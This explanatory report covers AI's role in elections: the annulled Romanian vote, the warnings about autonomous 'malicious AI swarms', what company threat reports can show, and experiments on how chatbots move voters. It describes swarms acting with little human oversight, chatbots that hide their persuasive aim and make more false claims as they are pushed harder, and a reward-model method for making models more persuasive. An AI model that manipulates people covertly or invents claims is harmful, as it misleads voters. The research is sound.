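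The intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified before the ruling contain little about AI-generated material. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the last two weeks of the campaign, some of them dormant since 2016. They also describe payments to influencers to promote Georgescu, including $381,000 from one TikTok user in a month, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Paid influencers and dormant accounts are older methods that don't require a language model or a deepfake.

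TikTok's recommendation system, which decides what each user sees, is also a form of AI, although in that sense every campaign on TikTok uses AI. The system probably mattered more than any text generator, because coordinated comments and hashtags can get such a system to show a video to more people.

The source of the money is also disputed. The Romanian news site Snoop later reported that the tax authority had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival of Georgescu's. The party denied having promoted him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections solely on the basis of classified intelligence, because the public can't check it.

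The case in Romania is therefore good evidence that covert promotion can help an obscure candidate reach a mass audience, but weak evidence about generative AI. Nobody can say how many of the Romanian candidate's roughly 2.1 million votes came from the promotion.

### Would swarms of AI agents change this?

In every operation in the table, people gave the instructions. Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in the journal Science in January 2026 that this may not last. They described "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal, vary what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. The Iranian operators approved ChatGPT's edits to their drafts, but a swarm could test many versions of a message on real communities around the clock and keep using the ones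 that worked.

Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could supply hundreds of apparently independent voices. It would also be harder to detect than older networks of fake accounts, which platforms often find by looking for copied text or simultaneous posts.

The usual reply is that writing was never the main obstacle for influence operations. Nimmo made this argument in 2024, when OpenAI published its first findings on them. He told reporters that AI helps with volume and translation, but that an operation without a credible way to reach people will still struggle (Michigan Public, 2024).

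At 250 views per tweet, STORM-2035 would need about 4,000 tweets to reach a million views. A model can write that many cheaply, but the operator must also keep enough accounts active to post them. Some of the views may come from other fake accounts or from the same few people. Even a million real views might achieve little, since television ads in the 2016 presidential race had little effect on viewers.

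The reply is less convincing than it was in 2024. Distribution depends partly on slow work such as joining groups, answering strangers and building a following, which AI agents could do cheaply. In the Iranian case, ChatGPT already helped with distribution as well as writing, because its help with guidelines and pitches was part of how the articles got into print.

But even a very capable swarm would face obstacles. Platforms can demand proof of identity and detect suspicious logins, people have limited attention however many accounts compete for it, and other campaigners can use agents too. A swarm would most likely make its first gains in small communities, such as a town's Facebook group before a council election, where thirty friendly accounts could look like a majority and nobody is watching for them.

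Researchers have begun to test whether models can run covert influence operations by themselves, but nobody has yet publicly documented a fully autonomous swarm that won a large audience in an election. Schroeder and colleagues present their account of swarms as a warning about what existing technology makes possible.

### What the threat reports can't show

Nearly all detailed knowledge of these operations comes from the companies whose products the operators used. OpenAI and Anthropic can read prompts and drafts that outside researchers almost never see, but they can report only the operations they catch. In 2024, Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University cautioned in GZERO Media's *Generative influence* against reading too much into OpenAI's findings, and his caution still applies.

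An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. Others split the work between models, so each provider may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that a Chinese operator had used more than one AI model. These reports may therefore overrepresent careless operators, such as the Russians who described their own work to ChatGPT.

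The companies also choose which cases to publish, which biases the picture in the other direction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse. None of the influence operations in it involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, so they can't show what those models would add. A company that exposes an operation also has an interest in how the operation looks, since it is describing both the misuse of its product and its own success in stopping that misuse.

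Outsiders can check some of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* confirms that at least three of the Burke Institute's listed experts were current or former council staff, and that none of them had heard of the institute. Independent researchers also find operations on their own. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) uncovered more than 50 fake X profiles that used AI in a campaign urging Iranians to revolt. They judged that an Israeli government body, or a contractor working closely with one, was most likely responsible.

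The US government used to provide another check, but it cut back much of this work before the 2026 midterms. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with technology companies. Around the same time, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA put staff who worked on election disinformation on leave and stopped funding a center that shared threat information with state and local election officials. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center. A lack of federal warnings in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence that there were no foreign operations than it would have been in 2024.

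## How far can one conversation with an AI move a voter?

In chatbot experiments, researchers pay people to read and reply, so the results show how persuasive an argument can be once it has someone's attention. Most covert operations have no guaranteed audience. The best-known experiments of this kind on real elections are in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* by Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025.

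### Three elections and a ballot measure

About two months before the 2024 presidential election, Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans to rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. Participants also explained their preference in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to a chatbot, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Trump or for Harris, so some participants read arguments for the candidate they preferred and others read arguments for the opponent. After three rounds of messages, which took about six minutes, participants rated their support again.

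The researchers instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, to acknowledge the participant's views, and to support its points with compelling arguments. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes. Conversations about the candidates' policies moved people more than conversations about their personalities.

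Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, quote two of the conversations. In one, about whether the candidates could be trusted, the chatbot told a Trump supporter that Harris had created a children's justice bureau in California and championed a privacy law, and that the Trump Organization had paid a $1.6 million fine for tax fraud. The supporter answered that Harris was "starting to look really trustworthy" and might get their vote. In the other, the chatbot told a voter who leaned toward Harris that Trump's tax cuts and deregulation showed he kept his promises, whatever their impact. The voter replied, "I should have been more open-minded about Trump."

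Most people moved much less than these two. The table gives the average shift among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot, except in Massachusetts, where it gives the average for all participants. The Massachusetts chatbot discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

| Vote | Participants | The chatbot argued for | Shift on the 100-point scale | Switched their stated vote |
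|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris or Trump | 3.9 toward Harris, about 2 toward Trump | about 1 in 25 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki | about 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| Massachusetts, 2024 | about 500 | One side of the measure | 10 to 14 | – |

Accounts of the study differ on how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives 1.51 points, while Smithsonian magazine reports more than two. Both figures are smaller than the pro-Harris chatbot's effect on Trump supporters. People who already agreed with the chatbot became only slightly firmer in their views.

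The last column comes from a question about how people would vote if the election were held that day. Rand gave the figures to the news agency AFP, and The Star published AFP's story as *Studies* (2025). The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News that the chatbot changes how warmly people feel about the opposing candidate but not what they think of their own (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). That would explain why Americans whose ratings shifted seldom changed their vote.

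When the researchers contacted the American participants again a month later, about one-third of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, see this as an answer to critics who expect such shifts to vanish. But most of the effect had gone while the election was still weeks away. If changes in stated votes faded as fast as changes in ratings, one switch in 25 conversations would have become about one in 75. That is still roughly ten times the one in 800 that Kalla and Broockman estimate for ordinary campaign contact near a general election. However, unlike most voters who get a leaflet or a phone call, the participants had agreed to a six-minute political conversation.

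### How accurate were the arguments?

Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the left-leaning one, and that the pro-Trump chatbot was especially unreliable. The gap appeared even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

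A second AI model checked the claims because there were thousands of them, but it might share the political leanings of the models it was grading. Lin and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers and also asked politically balanced groups of ordinary people to judge the claims. These groups found the same gap between left and right. Rand explains the gap by saying that models repeat patterns in their training text, and that right-leaning material on the internet tends to be less accurate. The experiments did not test this explanation.

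Inaccuracy did not obviously make a chatbot more persuasive here. In the United States, the less accurate chatbot moved its opponents less, although Harris and Trump supporters may also differ in how easily they change their minds. Fact-checkers cannot rate some statements true or false, such as the chatbot's claim that Trump's policies, "regardless of their impact, demonstrate a certain level of reliability." Rand notes that accurate claims can also mislead by what they leave out. A chatbot that mentions the Trump Organization's fine but nothing that reflects badly on Harris gives a lopsided picture even if everything it says is true.

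### Seven models and a real campaign ad

Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but those ads were tested in separate experiments with different participants. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) made a fairer comparison by showing an ad to some of its own participants.

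Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants from Prolific, a paid survey website. On one issue, chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched either a 43-second video in which an advocate made the same case or an unrelated placebo video. The chatbots raised the share supporting the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the ad raised it by 13.5, so the conversation was about one and a half times as effective as the ad, not four times.

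The conversation also took much longer than the ad. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote about 600 words and the participant nearly 70, and the survey allowed more than eight minutes. The ad may have persuaded more per minute. Few people would watch a five-minute ad, so a campaign can't just run one instead, but few people may want to talk to a campaign's chatbot for five minutes either.

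The second issue was an increase in the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, which the chatbot argued against. A technical fault replaced the ad opposing the increase with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from one of their earlier studies, in which an ad had moved opinion by 9.7 points. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, the estimate fell to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. Such a large adjustment is a good reason to be wary of comparing a chatbot in one study with an ad in another, as Lin and colleagues did to get their factor of four.

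A second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and used newer models, and the chatbot always argued against the participant's view. In both experiments, half of the chatbots were told simply to persuade, and the other half were told to persuade with information, the instruction that had worked best in an earlier British study. The table shows how many percentage points each version moved opinion, averaged over the issues.

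| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| **November 2025** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues rank Claude first, GPT and Gemini close together in the middle, and Grok last. Averaged over both instructions, the November results were 18.7 points for Claude, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok. But this ranking depends on averaging the two instructions. With the plain instruction, GPT-5 did better than Claude. A campaign would presumably use whichever instruction worked best for its model, and the averages for GPT-5 with the plain instruction and Claude with the information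 instruction are practically equal.

Chen and colleagues conclude that instructing the models to provide information makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive. The evidence is stronger for GPT's decline. Its persuasiveness fell by more than four points in August and by more than nine in November, in two different versions of the model. Claude and Grok gained less than one point in August and about three in November, and chance could have produced gains of that size. Across all the models, the instruction made no clear difference.

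One possible reason for GPT-5's drop is that, under the plain instruction, it often urged people to take actions such as signing a petition or calling a representative. When Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques, these calls to action were associated with the largest changes of opinion. But the chatbot may have made them mainly to people who were already changing their minds, so they may not have caused the change.

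In the August experiment, every chatbot argued the side it was given. In November, Claude once declined to persuade a participant and discussed both sides instead. The safety training of four leading companies therefore did almost nothing to stop one-sided argument on two disputed policies, the minimum wage and college tuition, though arguing about either one doesn't involve deceiving anyone about an election.

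These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more persuasive. In a study by Velez and colleagues, a single conversation about basic income with Claude Sonnet 5 moved Prolific participants by 0.82 SD, compared with 0.56 SD for DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model. That study didn't include an ad and covered a different topic, so it doesn't show how much more persuasive Claude has become since Sonnet 4.5.

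### Why a famous candidate is harder to sell than a policy

An opinion can be thought of as an average of everything a person has taken in on the subject. Suppose a voter has absorbed 50 facts and impressions about a candidate that average 20 out of 100. If a chatbot adds three arguments that each count as 80, the voter's rating rises to 23.4. If the voter had absorbed only 15 facts and impressions, the same three arguments would raise the rating from 20 to 30. The numbers are invented, but they come close to the real difference between the United States and the other two countries.

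By 2024, Americans had heard about Trump almost daily for nine years, but few had heard much about psychedelics policy. Scientific American reports that people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, which also fits this account.

Party matters as well as knowledge. A Trump supporter who decides to vote for Harris must vote against their party, whereas a Republican can come to favor legal psychedelics and remain a Republican. Few Americans have settled views on basic income, and politicians as different as Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, which is partly why Velez and colleagues chose to study it. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues and in high-profile elections.

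Chen and colleagues' results complicate this. Chatbots shifted support by 10 to 20 points on the minimum wage and immigration, both familiar issues that divide the parties. These figures, like the 21 points for basic income, are large partly because they count a move from neutral to mild support in full. On the underlying five-point scale, the August conversations about tuition moved people by 0.57 points, or about 14 on a 100-point scale. This is still much more than the shift in the presidential race, so views on even a partisan issue seem easier to change than a vote for president.

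Direct evidence about little-known candidates is scarce, but Canada and Poland provide some indirect evidence because each race had a relative newcomer. Carney, a former central banker, became leader of the Liberal Party only weeks before the Canadian election, and Nawrocki, a historian, had never run for national office. Their opponents were well known: Poilievre had led the Conservatives since 2022, and Trzaskowski was mayor of Warsaw and had nearly won the presidency in 2020. If unfamiliarity explains the larger effects, arguments about the newcomers should have worked better than arguments about their opponents, but an average of ten points for the whole country can't show whether they did. It is also hard to attribute the difference to American polarization, since Polish politics is bitterly divided too.

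If both explanations are right, the most vulnerable contests are party primaries and nonpartisan local elections, where voters know little about the candidates and party labels don't help them choose. An experiment in a city council race would test this directly. It could also measure how much of the effect remains after the other candidate's supporters have replied.

The direction of the argument also mattered, but not consistently. In the November experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude moved opponents of the liberal policies toward them by 26 points and supporters away from them by only 12, and the other models showed a similar gap. Participants were not randomly assigned to a side, so the gap may come from the people rather than the models. Velez and colleagues found the reverse on basic income, where a single open conversation moved supporters by 0.42 SD and opponents by 0.22. These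 results are poor evidence that chatbots are generally better at arguing for the left.

### Do participants just say what researchers want to hear?

In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who had the openly persuasive conversation rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than the control group did. Some of them may have changed their answers to give the response they thought was wanted.

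Political scientists have tested how common this is. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to respond as the researchers hoped did not consistently produce the expected answers. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson review the wider evidence and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem.

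This is reassuring about surveys in general, but less so about studies that use a chatbot. The chatbot answers politely, acknowledges the participant's worries, and often asks whether its last point was convincing. Someone who has just typed "good point" may feel some pressure to give a matching rating a minute later, even if they have no wish to please the researchers.

The pattern of results is better evidence that the persuasion is real. Myers and Rosenbluth report that forbidding the chatbot to use facts and evidence cut its effect by about half in one experiment. If participants were only being polite, the effect should have stayed about the same. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why Canadians moved more than twice as far as Americans, or why part of the effect remained a month later. Participants could still have exaggerated by a point or two out of politeness, which would matter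 most for the American results, where the whole effect was only two to four points.

Researchers can also ask for something that takes more effort than moving a slider. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. People rarely accept unwanted email just to be polite to a researcher, so this is good evidence that conversations can change what people do.

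The extra signatures are weaker evidence that the changes in people's ratings are genuine. The chatbots that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore be good at getting supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

### Do paid participants pay more attention than voters?

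Lin and colleagues recruited people through online gig-work platforms who had agreed to finish a task, in this case an argument with a chatbot about a candidate. A voter at home can close the window, skim the reply or change the subject. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside experiments it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots at all. Rand makes the same point about his own results, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their paid participants gave a kind of captive attention that may be hard to get elsewhere.

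Even among paid participants, the effect seems to depend on who they are. Velez and colleagues found that Prolific participants moved by 0.56 or 0.82 SD on basic income, depending on the model. The registered voters in their main study, recruited by email, moved by only 0.36 SD on the same topic. Regular survey-takers may read more carefully or be more willing to change an answer. But the registered voters had also answered a question about basic income every week for almost two months, which may have made their opinions harder to change.

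The ad in the study by Chen and colleagues also suggests how much the study setting adds to the measured effect. A single viewing moved support for the tuition policy by 13.5 points. No campaign expects that from one showing of a television ad, and in real contests over ballot measures, campaign contact has moved the vote by about three points on average. People in the study had to watch the ad, and they gave their opinion straight afterward. The chatbot had the same advantages, so its lead over the ad is more believable than the size of either effect.

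Defenders of these experiments can answer that they were meant to measure how a conversation affects a voter who has it, not to predict election results. Estimating AI's influence on an election also requires knowing how many voters have such a conversation. Suppose a campaign in a state with five million voters persuades 1% of them to talk to its chatbot, and one conversation in 25 changes a vote. The campaign gains 2,000 votes, or 0.04% of the total, before subtracting any it loses because the effect fades or the other side's chatbot wins them back. If one conversation in ten changed a vote, it would gain 5,000. Either gain could decide a very close race, but doubling the share of voters who talk to the chatbot would add as many votes as doubling the chatbot's persuasion rate.

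Some voters do give a chatbot their full attention without being paid, because they went to it with their own question. They may read its answer more carefully than any survey participant. But Velez and colleagues expect these voters to be among the most politically engaged, and such people's opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

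## What makes an AI persuasive, and is what it says true?

Most of the chatbot experiments so far have used models much as companies sell them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead changed the models and their instructions to find out what makes them persuasive. Their study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), tested 19 models on 707 British political issues.

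Across the three experiments, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The experiments used the usual design, in which participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group chatted about something unpolitical. The chatbot had instructions to persuade the participant without revealing that aim. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

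The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a single 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, slightly more than the one-third that Lin and colleagues found in the US presidential race.

### Size matters less than later training

The table shows how many points on the 100-point scale each change added to the effect of a conversation.

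| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, for open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same, for commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be zero) |
| An instruction to argue with information | 2.3 |
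| Personal details about the participant | 0.4 |

Researchers often measure a model's size by the computation used in its initial training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same later training to ten open-weight models, the largest of which had used about 5,000 times as much computation as the smallest. Persuasiveness rose by 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Size made no clear difference among commercial models, which each company trains in its own way. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3.

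The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the gap between them must come mostly from post-training. This gap is larger than the study's predicted gain of 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI's methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer version more persuasive, or whether OpenAI knew it would have that effect.

### How to train a model to persuade

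Post-training a model for persuasion starts with records of whether people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues had 56,283 earlier conversations, with participants' ratings from before and after each conversation.

They cut each conversation into partial ones that ended after the first exchange, the second exchange and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained this predictor, called a reward model, on related tasks, such as predicting the participant's next reply, to keep it from fitting its examples too closely.

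In a live conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. Suppose a participant worries that a climate policy will raise heating bills. One draft gives figures on the savings from insulation, another tells a family's story, and a third asks how old the participant's boiler is. If the reward model predicts final ratings of 58, 55 and 54, the participant gets the figures. The chatbot then drafts a new set of replies to the participant's answer, so small advantages can add up over a conversation. The chatbot's weights stay the same throughout.

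The researchers also tried a simpler method. They trained open-weight models to imitate more than 9,000 conversations, selected because they had moved people further than their first ratings and backgrounds predicted. This added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. One likely reason is that some participants were ready to change their minds whatever the chatbot wrote, so some of the selected conversations were not especially persuasive. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, so it could compare them with successful ones.

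*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) seems to have found the opposite. The study gave 835 Americans short texts on ten political issues. Training a small model on persuasive arguments increased its effect by 0.30 SD, while further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03 SD. But the model had previously learned from conspiracy websites, so training on ordinary arguments may have helped mainly by making up for that poor start. With about 167 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a gain as small as the reward model's in the *Science* study.

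### What small models gained

Llama 3.1-8B is a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop. In an earlier version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when the reward model chose its replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg concluded that training can make very small models "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

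This is right about the result, but the small model relied on a large reward model, a version of GPT-4o that ran on OpenAI's computers. Training the small model by itself had achieved almost nothing. People who wanted to work without OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model, which the study did not test.

They would also need to collect their own data, because the researchers have kept the raw conversations private. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours, which would cost roughly $100,000 if participants earned $12 an hour. A government or a national campaign could easily afford that, but most individuals could not. If somebody published a finished reward model, individuals would not need to collect the data, and no AI company's refusals would stop them.

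Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

### Why information persuades

Rewriting a chatbot's instructions takes little effort and can make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could had an average effect of 8.3 points. The most effective chatbots were told to lead with new facts and evidence and to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion. Their average effect was 10.6 points, which is 27% higher.

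Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two techniques that human campaigners use, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by drawing out the listener's views. The researchers point out that these techniques may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people find AI less empathetic. A chatbot that starts by asking questions also has fewer turns left for arguments.

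The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 when its instructions stressed information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. But the instructions differed in other ways too. The information version also told the chatbot to cite studies and experts, which may have made it sound more authoritative.

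Experiments that limit the information an AI can give provide better evidence. In one of the election experiments, barring a chatbot from using facts cut its persuasive effect by about half. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that coached human experts could match an AI when it was held to human speed and message length.

Asking for more information doesn't always help, though. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a similar instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

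### More persuasive, less accurate

Nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings mostly agreed with the model's. The study counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, which is a low threshold, and 81% of them did.

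Several of the changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 percentage points |
| Reward model, open-weight models | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Information instruction, March 2025 GPT-4o | up | 62%, compared with 78% otherwise |
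| Training on successful conversations | no clear change | up 4.9 percentage points |
| Larger open-weight models with the same later training | up | up |

The last row shows that persuasion and accuracy can rise together. A larger model has learned more facts, which presumably helps with both. But newer and bigger commercial models were not reliably more accurate. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older.

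The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining the best model, training and instructions. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1. In these conversations, the chatbot made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all conversations. Participants in the most persuasive conversations therefore read an average of about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one overall.

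The evidence suggests that false claims are no more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, it became slightly less persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. Versions that made more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy therefore seems to be a by-product of pushing models to give more information. David Rand, one of the study's authors, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

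The test with made-up information was weak, however. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so participants read nearly the same mix of accurate and inaccurate claims with or without it. The test therefore can't show how persuasive a chatbot would be if most of its claims were false. A better experiment would keep the number of claims constant and randomly vary how many are false.

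If inaccuracy is a by-product of making AI persuasive, a campaign could remove much of it and keep most of the persuasive effect. The chatbots in the Canadian and Polish election experiments were told to stick to facts, and they still moved opponents by about ten points. Newer models may also have more facts to draw on before they start inventing them.

### Does it help to know the listener?

Many people began to fear messages tailored to each voter after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had targeted individual voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring. They put the participant's first rating and reasons into the chatbot's instructions, trained chatbots on conversations that came with details such as age and party, or gave such details to the reward model. Tailoring added an average of 0.4 points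 to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half of a town rents and half owns, and a campaign has two arguments for a housing policy. The cost argument raises support by 10 points among renters and 8 among owners, while the fairness argument raises it by 7 among renters and 9 among owners. Sending everyone the cost argument would raise support by 9 points on average, and sending each group its best argument would raise it by 9.5. The small gain from tailoring in the *Science* study suggests that most people respond to the same arguments in roughly similar ways.

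Earlier studies seem to conflict on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each person and found its tailored messages no more effective on average than a good generic one, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found a small advantage for political ads that matched people's personalities. Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran debates with 900 people and found that GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading that person than a human debater did.

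Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things. As Dalmiere and colleagues describe, the human debaters behind the 81.2% figure had no personal information, so the figure combines the benefit of that information with any advantage GPT-4 has over people. The figure is also an increase in odds, so if a human debater persuades one person in three, GPT-4 with that information would persuade just under half. People judged personality-matched ads to be more persuasive, but they can admire an ad without changing their minds. Hackenburg and Margetts compared tailored and generic messages from the same model, which is the right test of tailoring. The *Science* study made the same comparison with many more people, so it could detect a benefit too small for most other studies to find.

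*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of "personalized": signaling that a message is meant for the reader, giving readers information about themselves, and matching the content to what they think. Any chatbot can do some of this matching by responding to what the participant types. The supposedly generic chatbots in the *Science* study did so for about seven turns, so details about age or party had little left to add. But tailoring doesn't guarantee an effect even in a single message. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4's texts drew on each reader's profile but moved people no more than a neutral text did.

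Personal data may be more useful to a campaign for deciding whom to contact and which issue to raise. The *Science* study couldn't test this, because it assigned issues at random. It also didn't test an assistant that remembers months of a user's conversations.

### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability to produce relevant evidence quickly can correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories may have failed because the evidence wasn't convincing or specific enough. After people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed, their belief fell by 0.79 SD in one experiment and 1.15 SD in the other. Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg's *AI Trials Observatory* (2026) gives a lower average of 0.45 SD across nine trials. The lower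 figure is safer to use because the first studies of an effect often overstate it.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes one at a time to find out why these conversations work. Participants described a conspiracy theory and their reasons for believing it. A model summed up the belief in one statement, and participants rated it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The analysis included only people who started at 50 or above. Some of them would have given a lower rating the second time anyway, so the second experiment had a control group who talked with the AI about pets, firefighters or medical care.

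Belief in the theory fell about as much when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds or presented the conversation as a debate. The effect also changed little when the AI aimed to inform instead of persuade, wrote replies half as long, or sent a single tailored message. It weakened greatly only when the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning, even though it still said that the theory was false. People were therefore not simply deferring to a machine. AIhub describes another study in which the arguments worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

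These results suggest that persuasion depends mostly on facts, but they give less support to the idea that more facts are always better. If the number of claims mattered most, replies half as long should have worked less well. A short answer may be enough to address a conspiracy belief because the belief may rest on a few specific claims, whereas an opinion about taxes rests on many considerations. Shorter replies may also have weakened the effect a little without the experiment detecting it. With 137 people receiving them, it could reliably detect only a drop of about half or more.

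AI conversations can correct beliefs about elections too. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested them before the 2024 US election on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. The AI checked each person's claim and tailored its arguments either to the information they had given or to their values. Both versions reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and neither was clearly better. The strongest believers changed the most, although they had the most room to move down the scale.

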